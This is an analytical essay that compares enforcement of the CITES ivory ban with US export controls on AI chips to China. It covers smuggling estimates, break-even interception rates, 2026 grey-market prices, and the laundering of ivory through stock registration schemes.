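# What wildlife trafficking enforcement teaches about stopping AI chip smuggling

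## The ivory ban and the AI chip controls

In October 1989 the member states of CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora, voted to ban international commercial trade in African elephant ivory. In October 2022 the United States barred companies from shipping the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China without a licence. The ivory ban protects elephants, while the chip controls aim to slow a rival's progress in a technology with military uses. Both restrict a compact, expensive good that buyers still want, and smugglers have supplied those buyers anyway. Ivory smuggling continued for decades after the ban, and banned chips were entering China by the tens of thousands within about two years of the first controls.

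The ivory ban is thirty-three years older than the AI chip controls, and governments, conservation groups and economists have spent much of that time recording how traffickers evaded it and which countermeasures hurt them. Nobody appears to have published a full comparison with chip smuggling, so any lesson for chips is an inference by analogy, and its worth depends on how similar the two regimes and the two goods are.

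### How CITES controls a tusk

CITES dates from 1973, took effect in 1975 and has 185 members, called parties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species* (2026). The parties place species on one of three lists, or appendices, which determine what papers a specimen needs at a border. Appendix II holds about 97 per cent of all listed species. Traders may sell these abroad commercially, and in most cases need only an export permit from the country of origin. That country grants the permit if the trade will not harm the species in the wild. Appendix I holds species threatened with extinction. The parties prohibit international commercial trade in them, and the few lawful shipments, such as those for scientific exchange or breeding programmes, need both import and export permits.

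Each party to CITES appoints its own Management Authority, which grants or refuses permits, and a Scientific Authority, which advises on whether a given trade would harm the species. For an Appendix I specimen, the importing country's Management Authority first checks that the purpose is not primarily commercial. The exporting country may issue an export permit only after the importing country has issued an import permit. It must also satisfy itself that nobody broke its laws to obtain the specimen and that its scientists see no danger to the species. Inspectors can then compare the papers with the goods at both ports. A trafficker must deceive or bribe somebody in that chain, or keep the tusks out of the inspectors' sight.

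Before the 1989 vote, most African elephants were on Appendix II, so a country with wild elephants could license ivory for sale abroad on its own authority. The vote moved the species to Appendix I from January 1990, which ended these commercial licences. *CITES and the international trade in endangered species*, published by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), explains that an Appendix I listing in effect closes the international market.

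A good deal of ivory trade stayed legal despite the ban. CITES requires no permit for trade inside a country, so carvers and shops in consumer countries could go on selling. Ivory that predates the treaty's protection can travel on a "pre-Convention" certificate, which removes the need for an import permit, according to U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2024) guidance. Hunters may also take trophies home. From 2019 to 2022, African range states reported exporting 798 trophies, 450 individually counted tusks and a further 13,101 kg of tusks that Zimbabwe recorded by weight, according to CITES's *Report on the Implementation of Resolution Conf. 10.10 (Rev. CoP19)* (2025). The parties later returned the elephants of Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe to Appendix II under tight conditions. In 2025 Namibia asked them to loosen those conditions so that it could sell government-owned ivory.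 The advocacy group Humane World for Animals opposed the request, and the parties rejected it overwhelmingly, according to *CITES rejects bid to reopen trade in elephant ivory and rhino horn!* (2025).

CITES has no police powers, so the parties must enforce it themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service, the national laws of 65 of the 185 parties still fell short of the treaty's minimum requirements in November 2025. As a collective sanction, the parties can recommend that everyone suspend trade with an offending country.

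### Measuring an illegal trade in ivory

CITES monitors the ivory trade at two points: in the bush, where elephants die, and along the route, where officials seize tusks.

In the bush, ranger patrols report every elephant carcass they find at 69 African sites, which hold about half the continent's elephants, and 30 Asian ones. From these reports CITES calculates the Proportion of Illegally Killed Elephants, or PIKE:

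PIKE = illegally killed elephants found ÷ all elephant carcasses found

Using a ratio should largely cancel out patrol effort, since twice as many patrols will find roughly twice as many carcasses of every kind. But the ratio also changes when natural deaths do. If poachers kill 100 elephants in a year, another 100 die naturally, and patrols find them all, PIKE is 0.5. If a drought doubles the natural deaths the next year and poachers kill the same number as before, PIKE falls to 0.33. Drought did kill unusually large numbers of elephants at some southern African sites in 2023. CITES also warns that patrols may not find all carcasses equally easily, that sites report unevenly, and that some countries record elephants killed in conflicts with people as "illegal" deaths, even though they weren't killed for ivory.

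Poaching estimates also depend on statistical treatment. African sites reported 1,725 carcasses in 2023, of which 283 were of illegally killed elephants, a raw proportion of 0.16. The official PIKE estimate is 0.39, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.33 to 0.44. It is probably higher because the official model does not weight sites by the size of their elephant populations, which keeps a few places with many drought deaths from dominating the result. PIKE is an index of poaching pressure, not a count of dead elephants. It rose from 2003 to a peak in 2011 and has since declined, though central Africa, at 0.58, remains well above the average.

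TRAFFIC, a non-governmental organisation that monitors wildlife trade, runs the Elephant Trade Information System (ETIS), which collects records of ivory seizures going back to 1989. Governments and other sources reported 1,390 seizures totalling 18.2 tonnes for 2023, up from 1,221 seizures totalling 17.0 tonnes for 2022. More smuggling could explain the rise, but so could better customs work or fuller reporting, and TRAFFIC cautions against treating the raw totals as a trend.

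It therefore tries to estimate how much each country misses. One input is a law enforcement ratio, which is roughly the number of seizures a country made divided by the number that involved it anywhere on the route. A country that often appears in other countries' seizures but makes few of its own is probably letting a lot of ivory through, and the model adjusts for that. The adjustment needs route information, which only about half the records contain. A single batch of data can also distort the estimated trend. When South Sudan disclosed 246 seizures from 2016 to 2018, and none in the main classes of small items outside those years, the estimates for that period jumped and their margins of error widened. TRAFFIC leaves out records with unresolved queries, including the largest seizure ever reported to it, 9.2 tonnes in 2019.

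ETIS publishes its results relative to 2008, so they show direction but not tonnage. The latest weight index has stopped falling and may have turned slightly upwards, while PIKE in Africa was still declining. Both measures could be right, because ivory moving this year may come from elephants that died long ago. Midgette and Gore (2026) explain in *How illegal wildlife trade adheres to and defies conventional market behavior* that traffickers can warehouse tusks for years and release them when enforcement slackens or prices rise.

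### What the chip controls require

An AI accelerator is a processor that does huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel, which is most of the work of training and running an AI model. The American company Nvidia designs the accelerators that recur in smuggling cases, including the H100, H200 and B200. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and firms such as Supermicro and Dell build them into servers, commonly eight to a machine. Because chips differ greatly in speed, analysts count mixed stocks in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the computing performance of an H100 counts as two.

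The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its rule of 7 October 2022 aimed to limit China's ability both to buy high-end chips and to make them (*The United States Announces Export Controls*, a 2023 note for the American Society of International Law). The rule defines the controlled chips by technical performance. Exporters need a licence to sell them to China, and for most of the time since 2022 BIS has reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. For years this worked in practice as a ban on the best chips, but because the rule is legally a licence requirement, BIS can relax it by changing how it reviews applications.

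Nvidia responded by designing products that fell just outside the limits. One of these, the H20, was made for China and brought in almost $18 billion before Washington required a licence for it too in April 2025, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing. BIS, which enforces the controls, is a small agency. Grunewald and Fist (2025) counted six BIS export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

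American law also claims authority over chips after they are exported. A CITES permit covers a crossing between two states, each applying its own law, while the American controls cover the first export, any re-export from one foreign country to another, and transfers between users inside a foreign country. They also cover goods that never enter the United States. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, BIS controls items made abroad with US technology, as Su and Gorin reported in *US Export Controls on China Chips Hit 3-Year Mark, Are They Working?* Without that rule the controls would miss much of the trade, since a chip made in Taiwan can be installed in a server in Asia and sold to an Asian customer.

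The controls also depend on ownership. A company headquartered in China has needed a licence for controlled chips since November 2023, even for an office or data centre elsewhere, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The controls are hard to enforce inside China. Grunewald and Fist note that Chinese law and a bilateral agreement reportedly restrict BIS investigations there, and reselling the chips is legal under Chinese law.

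An inspector can suspect nearly any commercial consignment of tusks crossing a border on sight, but a rack of servers bound for Malaysia looks the same whether it will stay there or travel on to Shenzhen. The usual offence with chips is diversion, which means moving a controlled good from its declared buyer, place or use to a prohibited one. The goods may be lawful until then.

The rules have tightened and loosened several times:

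- October 2022: BIS requires licences for exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- October to November 2023: BIS widens the controls to close gaps in the 2022 rule and adds the requirement that follows Chinese headquarters abroad.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorts countries into tiers.
- April 2025: Washington requires a licence for the H20.
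- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule.
- July 2025: Washington lifts the H20 restriction, after which China restricts H20 imports itself.
- January 2026: BIS replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips such as the H200, under conditions that Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists.
- May 2026: BIS (2026) publishes guidance confirming that the headquarters requirement has applied throughout.
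- November 2026: BIS rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule, restricts the use of chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies remotely, and extends licensing to five more countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes.

### The size of each trade

The most cited figure for ivory comes from the United Nations, which in 2020 estimated gross illicit income from African elephant ivory at $400 million a year, within a range of $310 million to $570 million, for the years before COVID-19 disrupted supply chains. According to Midgette and Gore, the UN used data from the two CITES monitoring systems to infer that poachers killed about 10,000 elephants a year and that about 100 tonnes of ivory reached the market after seizures. As a check, they multiply the 100 tonnes by $4,500 a kilogram, a retail price they call arbitrary but reasonable,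 and get $450 million. The two estimates are close, but both depend on the same 100 tonnes, so any errors in PIKE and ETIS affect both.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. Epoch AI uses two methods. It adds up the chips that indictments and journalists describe as diverted or missing, then corrects for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gives a median of about 530,000. Separately, it multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each seems to handle, which gives a median of about 700,000.

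Averaging the two estimates produces a narrower interval than either has. That is justified only to the extent that errors in the two kinds of evidence are independent, and several of the same cases appear in both. The recorded allegations total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about nine-tenths of which come from two cases. In one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, appeared to hold tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. Most of the allegations in Epoch AI's list had not been proved in court when Epoch published the list in April 2026.

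The largest unknown is the share of chip smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent in its main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a footnote, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. ETIS has the same problem, but it can estimate how much each country misses from records of thousands of seizures, about half of which include routes. No such database exists for chips.

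An earlier estimate by Grunewald and Fist gave a median of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's estimate for that year is 169,000, but it uses the dealer model from their CNAS work, so the two figures only weakly corroborate each other. Customs statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* presents this gap as consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips on that route.

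The two trades can be compared roughly in dollars. Six cases in Epoch AI's list come with a total at manufacturers' prices. Four of them work out to between about $18,000 and $25,000 per H100-equivalent. The other two are Megaspeed, at about $15,000, and a broker called Mike, at $37,500. At the prices in the first four cases, 660,000 H100-equivalents would be worth about $12 billion to $16.5 billion, or roughly $6 billion to $8 billion a year over 2024 and 2025. That is fifteen to twenty times the UN figure for ivory. Even at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, chip smuggling would be several times as large as the ivory trade.

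### Differences between the two goods

An AI server costs about as much per kilogram as an elephant tusk. Grunewald and Fist report one order of 2,400 smuggled H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. An eight-chip H100 server weighs around 130 kg, so it sells for about $3,000 a kilogram at that price, or about $1,500 at the $25,000 a chip that manufacturers charged in some cases. Wholesale ivory in China cost $1,500 a kilogram in 2020. But a loose accelerator card weighs only a kilogram or two and can be worth more than $10,000 a kilogram.

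Ivory keeps for generations, so a dealer can stockpile it without necessarily losing money. A smuggler who stockpiles chips loses money because buyers move on to newer models, even though the old ones work for years. Nvidia's B200 generation launched at the end of 2024, and by the middle of 2025 the B200 was the most sought-after chip on China's grey market.

The harm from the ivory trade also comes before the smuggling, while the harm from chips comes after it. On the UN's figures, each elephant yielded about 10 kg of marketed ivory, and the animal is dead before the tusk reaches any border. A customs officer who seizes the tusk can punish the trafficker and perhaps discourage the next hunt, but cannot undo the killing. Elephant herds recover slowly, because pregnancy lasts 22 months and females begin to breed at around ten. A smuggled chip is useless to its buyer until someone switches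 it on, so an officer who seizes it on the way prevents all the harm. A single chip that gets through hardly matters, because it is about one two-millionth of China's stock on Epoch AI's median estimate. The running total does matter, and it has been growing. Epoch AI's median for 2025 is three times its figure for 2024.

Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told a congressional committee that smugglers have copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before an inspection. Factory serial numbers are the one feature that might otherwise seem to make AI chips far easier to police than ivory.

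| | African elephant ivory | AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | Wild elephants, with a potential range across 37 countries | One dominant designer (Nvidia), one main manufacturer (TSMC), a short list of server makers |
| Unique identifiers | None on a raw tusk unless officials mark it; DNA can indicate where the elephant lived | Serial numbers, which smugglers have copied |
| Durability | Generations; dealers can stockpile for years | Years of use, but demand shifts to each new model |
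| Price per kilogram | About $1,500 wholesale in China (2020) | About $1,500 to $3,000 as a complete server; over $10,000 as a loose card |
| Position of the main consumer country | China shut its ivory factories in 2017 | China permits resale of the smuggled chips |
| Cost of a leaked unit | About one elephant per 10 kg, killed before export | Extra computing power for the buyer, from the day the chip starts work |

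## Price gaps and the incentive to smuggle

A ban removes a good's legal supply but not the demand for it, so buyers bid up the price of whatever still reaches them. The price at the source depends on who else can legally buy. African ivory has almost no lawful export buyers, so a poacher has to take what a trafficker's agent offers. A trafficker who wants an AI server has to pay roughly what a data centre in Texas pays, because the makers can sell everything they produce to lawful customers. Ivory is therefore very cheap at the source and servers are expensive, which largely determines how much seizure each trade can survive.

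### The break-even interception rate

Suppose a smuggler buys one unit at price Ps, spends c on transport and bribes, and sells the unit for Pd if it arrives. Officials intercept a share s of shipments. The smuggler also runs a chance p of conviction, with a penalty worth F in money. The average profit per unit is

(1 − s) × Pd − Ps − c − pF

Setting this to zero and solving for s gives the break-even interception rate:

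s* = 1 − (Ps + c + pF) / Pd

Smuggling loses money on average if officials intercept a larger share of the goods than s*. For example, a smuggler might buy a server for $300,000, spend $15,000 on transport and bribes, and resell it for $450,000. Leaving punishment aside, s* is then 30 per cent. Ten such servers cost the smuggler $3.15 million, and if officials seize three, the other seven sell for exactly $3.15 million.

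The formula assumes a smuggler who cares only about the average result. A cautious smuggler would quit sooner, and one who collects payment in advance passes the risk of seizure to the customer. The expected penalty per server also falls as volume grows. A 10 per cent chance of a $5 million penalty adds $500,000 to the expected cost of smuggling one server, but only $5,000 per server if the same person smuggles a hundred. Penalties must therefore grow with the size of the operation to deter large smugglers.

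According to Midgette and Gore, poachers in Kenya received about $15 a kilogram for ivory in 1999, a peak of about $190 in 2014 and about $52 in 2018, while wholesale ivory in China cost $2,572 a kilogram in 2014, $1,000 in 2017 and $1,500 in 2020. If the poacher's price were the only cost, s* would be 93 per cent in 2014 and, using the 2018 poacher's price, 95 to 97 per cent at the later wholesale prices. Those figures are too high because an exporter also pays several middlemen, shipping costs and bribes. But s* stays above 80 per cent as long as all these costs together are less than a fifth of the wholesale price, or about $510 a kilogram in 2014 and $300 in 2020.

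Officials intercept far less than that. If the UN's pre-2020 estimate of 100 tonnes of ivory reaching the market each year still held in 2023, the 18.2 tonnes they seized that year were roughly 15 per cent of the total. The true share could be higher if the trade has shrunk since. Because the interception rate covers the whole journey, three checks in a row that each stop 42 per cent of shipments would together stop 80 per cent, but few ivory routes have even one check that effective.

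The same arithmetic explains why pressure on poachers has little effect on the final price. Midgette and Gore point out that traffickers could pay harvesters several times as much while raising retail prices by a far smaller proportion. Quadrupling the 2018 Kenyan price would add $156 to a kilogram that sold for $1,500 wholesale in China, or about 10 per cent. A job scheme that offered poachers three times their income could therefore lose them to a trafficker who paid more. Midgette and Gore see no strong evidence that poaching rises and falls with ivory prices, though they describe the price data as sparse and noisy.

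### Chip prices in China since 2024

The evidence for 2024 is mixed. Grunewald and Fist concluded from journalists' investigations that smuggled chips cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States and arrived within weeks. At a premium of 10 per cent, with transport and bribes at 5 per cent of the purchase price as in the example above, s* is below 5 per cent. But the buyer who ordered 2,400 H100s at $50,000 each paid twice what manufacturers charged in some other smuggling cases. At double the purchase price, s* is 48 per cent. Even thin margins were lucrative on orders of that size. Grunewald and Fist estimate that the profits from three cases in 2024 exceeded BIS's entire $55 million budget for export enforcement that year.

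Prices since late 2025 are easier to compare because most reports cover the same product, a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. Pan, Mo and Chen reported for Reuters in April 2026 that its price in China had risen from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to about 7 million, while the American price had risen from about $500,000 to $550,000. Later reports on the further increases include James (2026), *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, which draws on the Financial Times; *倒卖B300*, an October investigation by the business magazine Caijing (财经杂志); Downing (2026), *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*; and 方 (2026), *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, a Taiwanese report citing the South China Morning Post.

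The table gives s* for a smuggler who pays the full American price plus 5 per cent for transport and bribes, and ignores punishment.

| Date | Reported price of a B300 server in China | Break-even interception rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $590,000) | 10% | Pan and colleagues |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan (about $1 million) | 44% | Pan and colleagues |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) | 48% | James |
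| October 2026 | Over 17 million yuan (about $2.5 million) | 77% | 财经杂志 |
| November 2026 | $2.8 million | 79% | Downing |
| December 2026 | $3 million | 81% | 方 |

In about a year, the trade went from one that modest interception would have made unprofitable to one about as resistant to seizure as ivory. The early figure is less certain because the late 2025 price may have included tax. Chinese customs charges 13 per cent value-added tax on ordinary imports from Hong Kong, and a B300 contract that Caijing's reporters saw gave a price with tax included. If the late 2025 price did too, the seller kept about $518,000 on a server that cost $525,000 to buy and move, and lost money even without a seizure. In that case, smugglers who stayed in business must have paid less for servers or avoided the tax. At $3 million a server, the tax lowers s* only from 81 to 78 per cent.

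If officials intercepted a quarter of shipments in December 2026, a smuggler would still make an average profit of about $1.7 million per server shipped. If the chance of conviction were one in ten, the penalty would need to be worth about $17 million per server to cancel that profit.

These are asking prices, and few people may be paying them. According to 方, resellers in Shenzhen, the centre of the grey market, said they had run out of B300 servers, and buyers who needed a machine immediately had to settle for H200s, H100s or even A100s, which date from 2020. Caijing's reporters followed a broker who flew to Shenzhen in August and had not closed a sale two months later. He once joined forty or fifty people waiting outside a hotel where owners of B300s were supposedly staying, and found that all of them were middlemen too.

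### What a wide gap says about enforcement

A price gap that stays open means that something is keeping sellers out, whether fear of prison or the difficulty of getting servers, so the rise from 10 to 81 per cent does not mean that enforcement collapsed. If smuggling were easy in December 2026, more smugglers would bring servers in and undercut one another until the gap closed, much as Grunewald and Fist's low prices for 2024 suggest happened then. The industry sources who spoke to Pan and colleagues linked the spring shortage to the American crackdown, particularly the prosecution in March of a Supermicro co-founder.

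Demand was rising at the same time, so the crackdown does not explain the whole price increase. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated that Chinese models' share of the world's use of AI text generation rose from 5 to 32 per cent in the year to March 2026. Three Chinese developers reported that their usage had grown as much as six- or sevenfold since December. Higher demand and lower supply both raise the price, but higher demand increases the number of chips smuggled, while lower supply reduces it. Separating the two effects would require a count of the servers that arrived in 2026 as well as the price.

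Whatever its cause, the higher price benefits smugglers who can still get chips through. The price of a B300 server has risen about fivefold since late 2025, so smugglers' total revenue from it fell only if the number they sold dropped by more than four-fifths. Economists call demand inelastic when buyers cut their purchases by a smaller proportion than the price rises, and in such a market a successful crackdown leaves the remaining smugglers richer. Midgette and Gore cite an analysis that found demand for ivory and rhino horn highly inelastic. Some buyers' willingness to pay five times the American price suggests that demand for chips is similar, at least in the short run.

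New rules can also widen the price gap by raising prices in China and lowering them elsewhere. Soon after the November 2026 restriction on data centres that serve Chinese companies remotely, sellers offered thousands of B300s meant for those centres, according to *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026), and data centres in Asia looked for American tenants for their spare capacity. Inside China, customers who had lost their rented computing abroad turned to domestic suppliers, and the cost of renting a B300 rose by nearly 10 per cent. In the United States, the hourly rate fell from $7.72 in October to $7.19 in late November. The rule thus left owners of idle hardware needing buyers just as Chinese demand grew. If any of those owners sell without checking who is buying, smugglers gain a source that Nvidia's checks on new orders do not cover.

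The people who carry the goods receive little of the price gap. 财经杂志 interviewed a broker who had gone to prison for bringing leopard cubs into mainland China from Macau. In March and April 2026 he moved two B300 servers from Japan for a friend who told him they were worth 60,000 or 70,000 yuan each, and he thought 10,000 yuan was a fair fee. He later learned that the pair would have sold for more than 10 million yuan in Shenzhen. Offshore trading companies with access to approved buyers made the large profits. One industry insider said that servers obtained through regular channels came in batches of at least 128, which would cost about $70 million at the American price. The ivory trade is similar, with a poorly paid poacher at one end and a few well-funded exporters in the middle. Midgette and Gore suggest, while calling the idea speculative, that enforcement works best against those intermediaries,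 who handle most of the value.

### Stockpiling and delay

Stockpiling ivory helps traffickers wait out a crackdown. Midgette and Gore argue that it also favours a few patient, well-financed sellers, since small traders cannot afford to tie up their money for years.

The break-even formula can estimate how much a delay would reduce a chip smuggler's profit as buyers move on to newer models. Suppose the price of the $450,000 server in the first example falls by 2 per cent a month. An investigation that holds the shipment for a year before releasing it would cut the resale price to about $353,000 and s* from 30 to 11 per cent. If the price fell by 3 per cent a month, the smuggler would lose money after the same delay even with no risk of seizure. At these margins, delaying a shipment has much of the effect of confiscating it.

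In 2026, however, Chinese prices for old chips went up. James reported that five-year-old A100 servers had roughly tripled in price, to as much as 600,000 yuan, or $82,000. The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card with enough memory to run large AI models, went from about 50,000 yuan at the start of the year to as much as 130,000, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. Anyone who bought a B300 server for 7 million yuan in April and stored it could have asked 17 million for it in October.

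Rising prices also led sellers to break their contracts. Caijing describes how an owner might agree to deliver a B300 server in a few weeks for 7 million yuan, then find on its arrival that it would sell for 13 million on the spot market. Even after paying the buyer a 30 per cent penalty, the owner would make nearly 4 million yuan more by selling to somebody else. In September, a contract for delivery in four to eight weeks cost 10.3 million yuan, about a third less than a server already in Shenzhen. Part of that discount compensates buyers for the wait, and part for the risk that officials seize the machine on the way or that the seller defaults.

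So a chip's value falls with age only while newer chips keep arriving. The controls interrupt that supply, and the better they work, the longer an old chip holds its price in China. Delay hurts smugglers most when premiums are small, as they were for the B300 in late 2025. At a price of $3 million a server, a year's delay lowers s* only from 81 to 75 per cent if prices fall by 2 per cent a month.

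Hoarding chips is still a gamble on policy. President Trump has said that the United States might allow China to buy Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B300, within two or three years, once newer hardware is out. An announcement allowing those sales could wipe out most of a hoarder's profit overnight. Ivory is durable, but its price can also fall. A dealer who bought at the Chinese wholesale price in 2014 and sold in 2017, the year China shut its ivory factories, lost about 60 per cent.

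### Does scarcity raise demand?

Some economists of wildlife trafficking suspect that a ban can make a product more desirable. They draw on the idea of a Veblen good, a luxury that people want more as its price rises because owning it displays wealth. Midgette and Gore propose a wildlife version called Accelerating Demand for Novel or eXclusive Assets, or AD NOXA, in which poaching makes a species rarer, rarity makes its products more prestigious, and the added demand leads to more poaching. If this is right, a successful crackdown on supply could speed up a species' extinction.

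Their evidence is suggestive. Pangolins are mammals whose scales are used in traditional medicines, and both their price and the traffic in them appear to have grown rapidly for a time after CITES moved them to Appendix I. Collectors pay three to five times as much for critically endangered succulent plants as for less threatened ones. In experiments with rhino horn users in Vietnam, prestige, legality and the horn's origin influenced choices more than price did. But Midgette and Gore call the patterns in these markets correlational, and a rarer plant would cost more even if nobody cared about prestige. To establish AD NOXA, researchers would have to show that buyers want more of a product at the same price once they learn it is rare. The theory also fits ivory poorly after 2014, when Chinese wholesale prices fell while the international ban remained in force.

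The argument barely applies to AI chips. Companies buy them for computing power, and when the B300 became scarce, they turned to older Nvidia models, rented machines and gaming cards, whereas a collector who wants the rarest orchid won't accept a common one. Speculation is the closest equivalent to AD NOXA in the chip trade. Caijing found restaurant owners, gold dealers and bitcoin miners rushing into the B300 business because the price was climbing, and their inquiries and hoarding may well have pushed it higher. Speculative demand disappears when the price stops rising, but demand based on prestige can last for generations.

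Supply also responds differently to price. Higher ivory prices can't make elephants breed faster and encourage poachers to kill the animals that future supply depends on, whereas higher chip prices encourage manufacturers, including Chinese ones, to make more chips. 方 cites a Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, three of China's largest technology companies, have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets towards Chinese chips. If those chips become good enough, the premium on smuggled Nvidia servers will shrink, and so will the incentive to smuggle them. Conservationists can welcome substitutes for ivory, such as the plastic now used for piano keys, but for the United States the result would be mixed, because the controls are meant to limit China's computing power, whoever makes the chips.

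## False permits and false paperwork

Seizures hurt smugglers only if inspectors can tell smuggled goods from legal ones, which they mostly do by reading papers. A trafficker with convincing papers runs less risk at every later checkpoint and can sell openly to buyers who would never knowingly deal with a smuggler. Laundering means giving illegal goods papers or a sales history that make them pass as legal. In the 1980s, ivory dealers got papers for hundreds of tonnes of doubtful ivory through a scheme that CITES itself had set up. American prosecutors say chip smugglers have used false buyers, destinations and cargo descriptions.

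### The 1986 registration of ivory stocks

Before the ban, countries with wild elephants licensed their own ivory exports, and a customs officer in Hong Kong or Japan could not easily tell whether a country's permits reflected its elephant population. In 1985 the CITES parties agreed to limit the trade with quotas. Each exporting country would announce how many tusks it meant to export that year, and importing countries would refuse any outside that quota. Poached tusks would then have no papers and, in theory, no lawful buyers.

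The quotas covered new exports from Africa, but dealers elsewhere already held large stocks. The parties gave owners outside the range states one chance to register their ivory with the CITES Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. Owners could then trade any ivory they had registered by 1 December 1986. Webber, Shepherd and Krishnasamy, who studied Singapore's ivory trade for TRAFFIC's bulletin, list eleven countries and territories with registered stocks, including Belgium, Portugal, Hong Kong and Japan.

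Singapore has no wild elephants, but in the 1980s it was a major centre for re-exporting legal and illegal African ivory. It did not join CITES until early 1987. The CITES Secretariat had asked all parties to stop trading ivory with Singapore, and that request stood until the registration deadline. Dealers there still registered 270,474 kg of raw ivory, or 55,819 tusks, along with some cut pieces. At two tusks per animal, the tusks came from about 28,000 elephants. Burundi, which had almost no elephants, registered about 89.5 tonnes.

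Singapore held about 42 per cent of all registered ivory by weight, which implies a world total of roughly 650 to 700 tonnes. Singapore and Burundi together held more than half. The total equalled six or seven years of illegal trade at the rate the UN later estimated.

A tusk from a poached elephant could become legal in four steps:

1. A smuggler took the tusk out of Africa and sold it to a dealer in Singapore, where CITES rules did not yet apply.
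2. The dealer stored it while the Secretariat's appeal discouraged lawful importers.
3. Before the deadline, the dealer declared the tusk and the Secretariat registered it.
4. The dealer exported it as registered stock, and customs officers at the other end had no reason to stop it.

Webber and colleagues report that most of Singapore's registered ivory quickly went onto the international market, mainly to Hong Kong and Japan.

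### Who gained, and the road to the ban

Registration most benefited whoever held the most ivory of doubtful origin. For every $10 a kilogram it added to the value of raw ivory, Singapore's owners gained about $2.7 million. A dealer who had refused to buy suspect tusks had nothing to register, and now had to compete with people who could sell theirs legally.

The timing made this worse. The parties agreed on the scheme in the spring of 1985 and set the deadline for the end of 1986, so dealers had about a year and a half to buy cheap undocumented tusks and register them. Nobody knows how many of the 55,819 tusks came from elephants killed in that period, but an amnesty announced in advance raises the price dealers will pay for illegal goods until it closes.

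Raw ivory prices rose in the late 1980s even though several hundred tonnes of ivory had recently become legal. The rise was partly due to the yen, which nearly doubled against the dollar between 1985 and 1988, since Japan was one of the largest buyers. High prices kept poaching profitable, and the papers in circulation made poached ivory harder to identify.

Africa's elephants fell from about 1.3 million in 1979 to around 600,000 ten years later. That decline helped lead to the 1989 vote to move the elephant to Appendix I, as did a large publicity campaign and import bans that the United States and European countries imposed earlier that year. But the registration had also damaged the main argument for a regulated trade, which was that officials could separate legal tusks from illegal ones. If they cannot, the only rule they can enforce at a port is one that does not depend on a tusk's history,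 and the Appendix I listing came close to that.

Singapore banned domestic ivory sales in 1989 but exempted registered stock. In 2012, Webber and colleagues visited 100 shops there for TRAFFIC and found ivory in 19. Every vendor who had it said it was old stock. The researchers thought this was probably true, because sales were poor, nobody in Singapore carved ivory any more, and the number of pieces on display had dropped by almost 95 per cent in ten years. They could not check the claim against the register, because the authorities kept the figures for registered stock confidential.

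### Japan's tusk register

Japan requires owners to register a whole tusk before they sell it or give it away. For years the government accepted little more than the owner's account of when and how the tusk had entered the country. In *Ivory Towers*, a TRAFFIC study of the Japanese market, Kitade and Nishino (2017) put new registrations at about 10 tonnes a year. Much of this was probably genuine, because Japan imported a great deal of ivory before the ban and ageing owners were disposing of it. But a dealer could have registered a newly smuggled tusk by giving the same kind of account.

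The register was also easy to avoid. Japan demanded proof of legality only for whole tusks, which made up fewer than 1 per cent of the roughly 5,000 ivory items the researchers saw in shops and markets. A tusk cut into blocks for name seals needed no proof. Even among whole tusks, sellers advertised 68 per cent without the legally required registration card. Of 50 antiques-buying businesses the researchers sampled, 38 wanted to buy ivory, and half of those said no legal procedure applied. At least three admitted they would evade the rules.

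In 2017, police investigated two antiques companies for buying unregistered tusks. The cases involved 39 suspects and 27 tusks, and neither led to a prosecution. Both companies had notified the government, as the law required, that they dealt in ivory.

Seizure records suggest that tusks were mostly leaving Japan illegally rather than entering it. Between 2011 and 2016, officials, most of them Chinese, seized 2.42 tonnes of ivory smuggled out of Japan. Seizures of ivory smuggled into Japan came to only 43 kg. Japanese authorities made few seizures of any kind, so they may have missed some imports, but Kitade and Nishino also cite a finding from ETIS, the CITES seizure database, that Japan was not a significant destination for ivory then leaving Africa. The evidence that smugglers laundered fresh African ivory through the register is therefore weak, but there is much better evidence that old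 tusks moved from the legal market to the illegal one and that the register did little to stop them.

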